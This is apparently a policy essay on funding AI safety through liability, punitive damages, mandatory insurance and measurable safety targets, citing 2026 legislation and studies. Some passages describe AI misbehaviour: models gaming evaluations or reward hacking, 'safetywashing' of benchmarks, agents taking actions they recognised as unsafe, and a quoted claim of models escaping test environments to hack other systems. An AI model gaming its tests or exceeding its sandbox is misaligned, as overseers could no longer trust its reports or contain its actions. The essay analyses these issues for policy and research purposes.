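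Suppose the trial system was certain to do $5 million of harm by deceiving recruits and another $5 million by miscalculating doses. EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the dosing errors, so EA is 0.6. Of the $2 billion in punitive damages, the deceived recruits would get about $1.67 billion and the patients given the wrong doses about $330 million. If the developer halved the dosing errors, N would fall by 10 per cent and so would its total punitive damages, but it would have to deal with the deception to save more.

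This is a good answer as long as some accidents still happen. As Weil acknowledges, a developer that eliminates every compensable harm pays no punitive damages, whatever the remaining risk of catastrophe. To set the weights, a court must also know which precautions would make a catastrophe less likely, and researchers disagree about that. If a jury wrongly gave the dosing errors a high weight, the company would have an incentive to improve its system's arithmetic rather than reduce the risk of catastrophe.

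### Estimating a risk that did not happen

N is the hardest number to estimate. If one expert tells the jury that the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was one in a thousand and another says it was one in a million, N is $1 billion by the first estimate and $1 million by the second.

Weil replies that any policy against catastrophic risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. Regulators have to make their estimate before a system has failed, while a jury can examine how it failed and hear experts from both sides. Even if juries set some awards too high and others too low, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount, provided there is no consistent bias.

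The proviso may be hard to meet. The jury has to estimate what a reasonable developer would have thought the risk was when it deployed the system, just after hearing how the system deceived sick people. That could easily make a catastrophe seem more likely than it was. The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that increases damages according to how many dangerous features on a checklist the system had. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, and many of the features, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree.

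Liability could also discourage developers from studying their own models. An internal test that finds a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe would give plaintiffs strong evidence. Weil's definition partly prevents this because N depends on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so skipping a standard test would not reduce the damages. But running a new kind of test that a reasonable developer would not yet know about could still increase them, and safety research produces such tests.

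### Harms that courts cannot trace

Even under strict liability, a victim has to show that the defendant's system caused the harm. Weil thinks this will often be easier for AI than for pollution, because a particular system will have injured particular people. But the evidence will mostly be in the company's files, and another reader of Weil's post pointed out that ordinary people can't afford the legal procedures to obtain it. The prospect of a $20 million award would help them find a lawyer.

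Several companies may also share responsibility, such as when one builds a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. In most American states, according to Weil, a victim could collect the whole award from any one liable company, which could then recover part of it from the others. This helps if one of the companies is small, but Weil estimates that adding defendants would increase the largest payable award less than tenfold.

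Courts cannot assign liability across longer chains of cause and effect. Weil considers what might happen if Meta published the weights of a powerful model. If terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But nobody could plausibly sue Meta if Chinese developers learned from the model and began to catch up, OpenAI responded by rushing out a product, and that product hurt someone.

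Liability makes a developer pay for harm caused by its own products, but normally not for harm that others cause using research it has published. This is a serious gap when safety and capability knowledge are entangled. Suppose a developer discovers a better way to train honest models, and the method also makes them more capable. If the developer uses the method only in its own products, it will pay for any extra harm that the capability gain causes. If it publishes the method and a rival uses it to build something dangerous, the developer will normally pay nothing.

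### Does liability pay for research?

A developer facing large damages can fund research into making the model safer, or it can delay the model's release. Weil told the AXRP podcast that a company unsure about a system should hold it back for perhaps six months until better interpretability tools are available. That would be sensible caution, but the company would be relying on someone else to develop the tools.

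Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, a review of the evidence on liability and innovation, use a simple model to show when liability encourages research. A firm already sells one technology and can try to develop a new one. It chooses x, the probability that it succeeds, and a higher x costs more. The firm's best choice is:

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N) × H

Here b_N and b_O are the profits from the new and old technologies before any legal costs, and r_N and r_O are their probabilities of injuring someone. H is the expected legal cost of an injury. A higher H increases research on the new technology if it is safer than the old one and reduces that research if it is riskier.

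Suppose a safer product would add 0.1 to profit and reduce the probability of injury by 0.2. Doubling H from 0.5 to 1 raises x from 0.2 to 0.3. For a riskier product that would add 0.3 to profit and increase the probability of injury by 0.2, the same change lowers x from 0.2 to 0.1. Liability has the least effect on whether a firm starts a project when the new technology is far more profitable than the old one, unless the new technology is also extremely dangerous. Frontier developers expect large profits from each new model, so moderate liability might change how they build a model without making them abandon it.

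The model fits an early study by Viscusi and Moore (1993) of large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. When the expected cost of liability insurance was low or moderate, firms with higher costs did more research relative to their size. Research declined as costs rose only when costs were very high. The relationship came mainly from research on products rather than on manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore concluded that liability had on average encouraged firms to design safer products. But this is only a correlation, and companies that make complicated products may have both more lawsuits and more research for reasons unrelated to safety.

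Galasso and Luo's own work on medical devices is better evidence of cause and effect, because states changed their laws at different times. Between 1985 and 2005, many American states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, which made malpractice suits less costly for doctors. Medical device patents fell by an average of 15 per cent after a cap, and the fall was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. Patenting probably fell because doctors facing less liability had less reason to buy devices that would help them avoid mistakes, such as monitors and diagnostic equipment.

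A 15 per cent fall is large, but the number of patents with the greatest impact did not change. Weaker liability seems to have deprived patients of some useful improvements but few major discoveries. This pattern is less encouraging for AI safety, where the most important problems may need major discoveries.

Too much liability on the wrong companies can also stop research. In the 1980s Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants, which later failed in many patients. Lawsuits bankrupted Vitek in 1990, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents, excluding those for the technologies involved in the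 lawsuits, fell substantially over the next five years compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

If an AI developer went bankrupt after an accident, the victims might also sue its suppliers, including small firms that sell testing and monitoring tools. A liability law meant to encourage safety research should probably protect suppliers whose tools had no part in the harm, or some will leave the market.

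Galasso and Luo think the right division of liability between producers and users of AI depends on how autonomous the system is. The operator of a fleet of self-driving cars can collect data from all of them and correct a dangerous pattern, while a passenger can do very little. But a surgeon who operates with a robot still needs to train and prepare for a breakdown. Keeping some liability on surgeons would give them a reason to do both, and to demand robots that are safer and easier to use.

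None of these studies measured safety research separately. They counted patents or research spending, and a patent may cover a better monitor that improves both safety and performance. The results suggest that moderate liability is compatible with innovation and probably shifts it towards safer products, but they do not show how much alignment work an AI developer would fund.

### A finding that protects every developer

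Even a developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend too little on knowledge that others can use. Suppose five developers face the same danger, and a $50 million project would find a way to reduce it, saving each of them $20 million in expected damages. The project would save $100 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $30 million, so the work would not get done. Stricter liability is a clumsy fix. The law would have to multiply damages by two and a half before one developer could break even on the project, and developers would then pay too much for every ordinary accident.

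Weil accepts that developers will probably underfund alignment and safety research even if they expect to pay for their accidents, because such research is a public good, like basic science. He would supplement liability with prizes, subsidies and direct public funding. Funders would again face the problem of deciding which research to pay for, although liability would at least give developers a reason to use the results.

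Entanglement changes which projects developers fund. If the same $50 million project also made the developer's product worth $40 million more, its total return would be $60 million, so the developer would fund it and have good reason to keep the method secret. Liability can make a purely protective tool such as the detector profitable when the company that builds it keeps most of the benefit. Among projects that produce general knowledge about how to make models safe, those that also improve capability are again the most likely to get private funding.

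The five developers could share the cost, since each would pay $10 million and save $20 million. But each would prefer the other four to pay, and competition law may make them wary of cooperating. One developer could instead license the method to its rivals, though it would have to describe the method well enough to sell it without revealing enough for them to copy it.

The medical device study suggests another way liability could lead to investment in safety research. A hospital that is liable for what its AI agents do has a reason to buy a tool that monitors them. By selling the tool to thousands of hospitals, its maker can recover research costs that no single hospital would pay. This works for products such as monitors and tests, but it would do less for a new theory of why models deceive people, because a theory is hard to sell.

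### European and American law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to new products from 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

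Two defences in EU product liability law weaken its effect on research. The first, which member states can remove, lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the manufacturer pays nothing for failing to expand that knowledge. The second lets it escape liability by showing that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, so an accident during a developer's internal tests would mostly fall under national negligence law.

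The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the argument over who should pay for harm, including harm during testing. One of Jahangir's guests, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach.

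In the United States, victims mostly depend on each state's ordinary negligence and product liability law. California's SB 1047 would have given liability a bigger role, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state proposals focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over that bill. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, three state frameworks for frontier AI cap a developer's total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. This liability consists of penalties for breaking the frontier rules and is separate from any damages a victim might win.

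Campaigners want states to go further. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model strict liability bill that would let victims sue individually or as a class, forbid developers from making customers waive their rights, and allow claims for six years after a victim discovers the injury. It would also stop developers from passing the cost to others by contract. The institute's second model bill would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model.

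Members of Congress disagree about the direction of reform. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary, allow private parties, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General to sue. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticised burdensome state AI laws but did not address product liability, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI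 Developers*.

Weil's punitive damages would need a larger change in the law. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which is harder to prove than negligence. They have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that never happened. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the clinical-trial example they are 200 times the compensation. Economists have argued for decades that courts should drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, without much success. Weil thinks legislation is more likely to work, and developers would also know what to expect before the first accident.

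The draft SAFE AI Act also includes what Hashim and colleagues call "an ambitious liability regime", which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the concern of its co-sponsor, Rep. Sara Jacobs, who complains in her office's announcement that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The victims in such cases have no contract with the developer and no control over its tests.

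Much would depend on whether the rule considers the user's intentions or the developer's, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions does what its user intended but not what its developer intended. If the rule covered only accidents, developers would have a stronger reason to study why models disobey than how people misuse them. Compensation for victims would also not cover catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. But Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could add strict liability for misuse or try Weil's punitive damages, though the Supreme Court might not accept them.

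## Insurers as private regulators and funders of safety research

If the law made AI developers insure against the harm they might cause, their insurers would collect a premium every year and pay the victims after an accident. The insurers would therefore profit from any safety research that made claims rarer.

Insurers could pay for research that no single developer would fund, even under liability. In the earlier example, a $50 million project would save five developers $20 million each in expected damages, so none of them would fund it alone. An insurer that covered all five would expect to save $100 million and could fund the project itself. It would only have to judge whether the work would reduce claims, not whether it counted as safety or capability research, and it earns nothing when a client's model gets better at writing code.

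The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for insurers as private regulators in 2012. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of their paper, argues that government regulators usually have no information advantage and are not paid for performance. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. It can charge careless clients more, inspect them, insist on particular safeguards or refuse to cover them. American car insurers also jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

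### Moral hazard and Trout's test

Insurance also makes accidents cheaper for whoever causes them, so insured people may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes comparing insured developers with developers that face liability but have no insurance, and judging insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness its cover encourages.

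Suppose such a developer has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year. Once insured, it drops some precautions and the chance rises to 1.5 per cent. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then reduce it to 0.8 per cent, insurance has made the public safer. If they reduce it only to 1.2 per cent, the insurer can truthfully say that it prevents accidents, but the public would have been safer without insurance.

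Insurance can pass this test only if developers would take too little care without it. Trout thinks frontier developers do take too little care, at least with catastrophic risks. He has an interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several AI insurance start-ups. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) states that he finished the research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

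### Why frontier AI might fit

The textbook reason for compulsory insurance is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they might owe. Trout once treated this as the main problem in AI, but changed his mind after looking at the companies' finances. He estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves, although many start-ups probably could not. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

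Trout puts more weight on competition. Developers already pay for safety work that makes their products better, such as reducing false answers, because customers notice. They have much less reason to study rare catastrophes, especially if rivals can use the findings. If he is right, the market already pays for much of the entangled research, and insurance would be most useful for work that customers don't reward.

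The developers also share a reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. A similar AI accident could hurt every developer, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Trout adds that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and that the developer most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most.

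### A narrow mandate

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover critical infrastructure failure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both of which ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, because a captive would not check the parent's judgement.

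He expects a broader mandate to achieve little. If thousands of companies each had to buy $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI accidents, insurers would compete for customers, charge everyone roughly the same and learn the true risk only from claims. An insurer with a few very large policies has to assess the risk before any claims come in.

An insurer might also refuse to sell cover. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the amount insured. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government should therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers don't. Either body would probably have a monopoly, so it would keep more of the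 benefit from any research it funded.

At a premium of 10 per cent a year, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million annually. Five developers would together pay $1 billion, and an insurer that spent a twentieth of this on research would spend $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. But if excellent safety work halved a developer's premium, the $100 million saved would be only what the developer in the release-gate example would earn from ten days of sales. The insurer would have the most influence through its power to refuse cover, since under a mandate cover would amount to a private licence to operate.

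Trout expects an insurer to support research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability. It would not pay for entirely new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its clients' existing products, although some researchers think such methods will be necessary.

A mutual also has a weakness when safety and capability research are entangled, because its owners would be AI developers with good reason to prefer projects that both reduced claims and improved their models. They could run a joint capability programme and call it loss prevention. Insurance companies that owned a pool would lack this motive, but Trout thinks the pool would invest less in preventing losses than a mutual would.

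The policy limit also affects which research an insurer would fund. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one. It would pay for research that made large accidents less likely, but not for research that only made the very worst ones smaller.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is Trout's best precedent. In 1957 Congress required plant operators to carry liability insurance and provided government money for losses above the insurance limit. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it rates as riskier.

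The pool already insured operators when Three Mile Island melted down. Afterwards the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. It also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Operators have to belong to the institute to buy the mutual's cover, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. However, federal regulators were inspecting the same plants and could revoke their licences, so we can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from insurance.

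The insurers also seem to have estimated the risk well with very little data. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. The government's estimate was one in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums usually include a margin for profit and uncertainty, though, so the insurers may have got close partly by being cautious.

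### Terrorism and pollution

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks they faced $32.5 billion in claims, and many excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The government became a reinsurer, an insurer of insurers, but it charges a flat rate and collects it only after a loss. Trout cites evidence that this made American insurers less careful than those in comparable countries.

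Specialist firms now sell models of terrorism risk, which can help insurers set prices but don't prevent attacks. Trout offers no evidence that insurance reduced losses from terrorism. He concludes that insurers handle a danger badly until they notice it, and reasonably well after that.

Evidence from pollution insurance supports Trout's theory more directly. In the studies he cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance against large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

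### The case against, from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that AI insurance will resemble cyber insurance, which it describes as largely ineffective at reducing policyholders' exposure to attacks. Insurers had little data because companies hid most incidents, and old data became a poor guide as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

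Insurers mostly assessed their clients with long questionnaires, which often failed to show whether a company had set up its safeguards properly. They therefore based most premiums on a client's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. More thorough inspections would have annoyed clients, who could move to a less demanding insurer.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, standard in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. One reason is that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes keep the findings out of the records so that plaintiffs can't obtain them, which also prevents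 everyone else from learning what went wrong.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have started to scan their clients' systems continuously, and that the business is profitable. In 2017, the year of the costly WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only about 32 cents for each dollar of premium. But the low payouts mostly show that insurers protected themselves, partly by excluding catastrophes. Trout blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021, but the pandemic can't explain the ransomware claims of 2019.

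Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, another legal scholar, had earlier made a more general criticism. They regard most of what insurers do about safety as an attempt to contain the moral hazard that insurance creates, and see large obstacles to insurers reducing risk below what it would have been without insurance. They also point out that if one insurer pays to make its clients safer, a competitor can offer those clients a lower premium and take the benefit.

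A monopoly insurer would answer the point about competitors, and Trout notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz think specialised insurers can be effective. But a monopoly could make things worse under negligence law, because courts usually compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. If the insurer funded a better safeguard, every client that had not adopted it would look careless, and the insurer might have to pay more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes. Without liability there would be little to insure, as Weil and Mackenzie Arnold told California's AI policy group in comments published by LawAI.

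### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 removing AI coverage from their policies. In August, Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, wrote that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

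Many other policies did not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to cause disputes too. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

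Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer have begun to fill the gap in AI cover, along with Munich Re and Chubb. In late 2025 their products covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers, and in January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding it. Hinton also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents, so insurers can't simply reuse the safeguards they already require.

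### Pricing without measuring

An insurer can collect enough to cover its claims without measuring how safe a model is, by basing premiums on the developer's size and how widely customers use its models. Trout argues that such premiums would at least discourage developers from deploying AI too fast. But a premium based on size works much like a compute tax and gives a developer no reason to fund safety research.

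Suppose two developers of the same size each have $2 billion of cover. One has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that would use all of it, so its expected claims are $20 million. The other has spent $5 million on research that halves the chance, so its expected claims are $10 million. If the insurer can tell which developer is safer and charges each its expected claims, the research lowers the second developer's premium by $10 million, twice what it spent. If the insurer can't tell, it charges both $15 million, which is $5 million less than each would have paid without the research. The second developer then only breaks even, while the first saves $5 million without doing any research.

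An insurer that wants to reward careful developers needs the same measurements as a tax inspector, a prize jury or a regulator. It can attack a client's model to look for weaknesses, as Trout suggests, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction. It can also require a specific safeguard as a condition of cover without knowing exactly how much the safeguard reduces the risk. But it would learn little from either approach about a catastrophe that has never happened.

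An insurer has an unusually good reason to pay for better measurements, because it loses money when it misjudges a client's risk. A monopoly insurer with $50 million a year for research might do best to spend much of it on safety tests, which regulators and other funders could also use.

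## Whether safety can be measured well enough to pay for or require

Researchers who test their own model to find its flaws have no reason to cheat, and even a rough test can teach them something. A test has to be much better once a prize, an insurance premium or permission to release a model depends on it, because the developer then gains from a good score whether or not the model is safe. A measure of safety has to meet four conditions before anyone can rely on it in this way:

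- Someone can observe it. A model's answers are easy to observe, but its reasons for giving them mostly are not.
- It holds up before a third party. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may be rightly convinced that it is honest, but a court or a prize jury needs evidence that it can check for itself.
- It predicts how the model will behave in use. In the heart-drug example, steadier heartbeats did not predict survival.
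- A good result costs more to fake than to earn. Volkswagen evidently found it easier to recognise the emissions test than to clean up the exhaust.

Raising a prize or tightening a rule does not help a government if nobody can tell whether a developer has met the target. The difficulty of measuring safety probably limits most of the instruments more than a shortage of money does.

Safety benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare models. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of these benchmarks often did not know whether anyone used theirs, and one had often found safety benchmarks "quite lacking". Companies also run safety evaluations without benchmarks, and these evaluations are presumably harder for outsiders to check.

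### When faking pays

Suppose a government offers a $100 million prize for a model that does not deceive its users. A team that does the research honestly spends $15 million and has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so it gains $5 million on average. It could instead spend $2 million training a model to behave well on the sort of questions the judges will probably ask. If the judges wrongly accept 7 per cent of such fakes, faking also gains $5 million on average, and at any higher rate it is more profitable than honest research.

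Judges who catch 19 out of 20 fakes would therefore give a capable team enough reason to do the research. But faking is profitable once f exceeds 2 per cent, so it will attract teams that could not do the honest work. An honest team whose research has failed might also submit a fake. If ten teams submit fakes and the judges accept 5 per cent of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 per cent, twice the honest team's chance of success.

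A bigger prize has mixed effects. At $200 million, faking beats honest work only if the judges accept more than 13.5 per cent of fakes, but a fake is worth submitting if it has just over a 1 per cent chance of being accepted. A fine is more useful. With the original prize, fining teams $20 million for each fake the judges caught would raise the acceptance rate above which faking beats honest work from 7 per cent to 22.5 per cent. The judges would then have to distinguish fakes from honest failures, though, and a model that behaves well only on familiar questions could be a fake or an honest failure.

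*Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine-learning contests in which entrants divide their effort between creative work, which the sponsor values, and mechanical work that only raises the score. AI has made the mechanical work cheap, so the $2 million in this example would probably fall over time.

### Paying for part of a job

Honest developers also respond to what a funder measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. They discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers.

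In their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for an extra unit of measured work is:

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The worker takes k units of effort away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit spent on the measured one.

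Suppose a funder can measure work on training a model to refuse known kinds of dangerous request, but not work on finding out why the model sometimes deceives people. An extra hour is worth $1,000 when spent on refusals and $3,000 when spent on deception. If each extra hour on refusals takes 20 minutes from research on deception, the best bonus for an hour of refusal work is zero. If it takes 30 minutes, the best bonus is −$500, so the funder should discourage refusal work even though it is useful.

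Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result about a builder. The customer can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If care is essential and an hour spent on either takes the same effort, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time and neglect care. The customer should therefore pay a fixed price, provided the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

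The theory doesn't always recommend weak incentives. If work on refusals made the research on deception easier, k would be negative and the bonus should be larger than the refusals alone would justify. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and tie pay to results mainly for the first. A funder could similarly offer prizes for results that judges can check and pay other teams by grant or salary. This would work less well if a company moved its best researchers to whichever team was earning prizes.

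Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the same theory to AI benchmarks. With a single test, the best weight to put on the score is:

weight = w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the value of a higher score to society, x is how easily developers can raise it, r is the developers' dislike of risk and s is the random variation in the score. If x and r are both 1, a test with s = 0.25 should get 80 per cent of its full weight and a test with s = 3 should get 25 per cent. A noisy test is therefore a poor basis for a large payment even if it measures the right thing. Haupt and colleagues applied their method to ordinary capability tests, using what workers want from AI to measure value, so they do not estimate these numbers for safety.

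The distortion may also occur in the AI systems themselves. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to these systems, which have their own incentive to focus on whatever their trainers evaluate.

### Safety tests that track capability

Developers can raise many safety scores just by building a more capable model, then present the gain as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and their 2024 study measured how many benchmarks allow it.

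The researchers compared the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into one capability score for each model, using the weights that best separated the models from one another (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

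| Safety property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions, as a setting for research on supervision | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
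| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table measured capability at least as well as a typical capability benchmark. Roughly half of the study's safety benchmarks, including these four, correlated highly with capability.

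More capable models were better at recognising ethical norms but tended to behave worse in the games. Later tests of AI agents show a similar gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and reports that in several of them, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A funder that paid for ethical knowledge would probably get more capable models but might not get better-behaved ones.

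Sometimes the correlation between a safety measure and capability depends on the formula used rather than the property being measured. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration, the match between a language model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

Paying for better Brier scores would mostly mean paying for accuracy. The score adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for uncertain answers, and lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that is right 95 per cent of the time and always reports 100 per cent confidence scores 0.05.

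### Objections and later studies

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and a reader of its summary, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, raised a more basic objection. Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so their safety scores could rise with capability even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers removed weapons knowledge from their best models, as Moonshot did with hacking material, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the test. Someone could also lower a correlation on purpose by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

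One author agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for future models. He defended them as a starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models grow. That defense is reasonable for a researcher choosing a project, but a developer with millions of dollars at stake would dispute the choice of models.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how much the choice of models can affect the results. They ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. General knowledge correlated with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20 models. Two safety scores appeared to conflict among seven models, where their correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 among 18 models.

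Wang and colleagues also found that a model could do well on some tests without being safe. In the R-Judge benchmark, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came top of 18 models on AgentHarm and bottom at recognising harmless behaviour.

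According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Funders therefore do seem to have something to pay for besides capability. But the review also reports that several of the most-cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent audits.

### Paying for what capability does not explain

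A funder could try to remove the effect of capability from the safety score. It would plot safety against capability for many models and fit a line through the points, which gives the expected safety score at each level of capability. It would then pay a developer only for the amount by which its model's safety score exceeded the line.

This would change the incentives in the earlier example of three invented projects, each of which costs $6 million and adds 4 points of safety. Suppose the developer's model starts on the line, and the line rises by half a point of safety for each point of capability:

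- The detector adds no capability, so it gets credit for all 4 points.
- Human-feedback training adds 4 points of capability, which explain 2 of its safety points, so it gets credit for the other 2.
- Extra pretraining adds 12 points of capability, which would normally bring 6 points of safety. It brings only 4, so it gets no credit.

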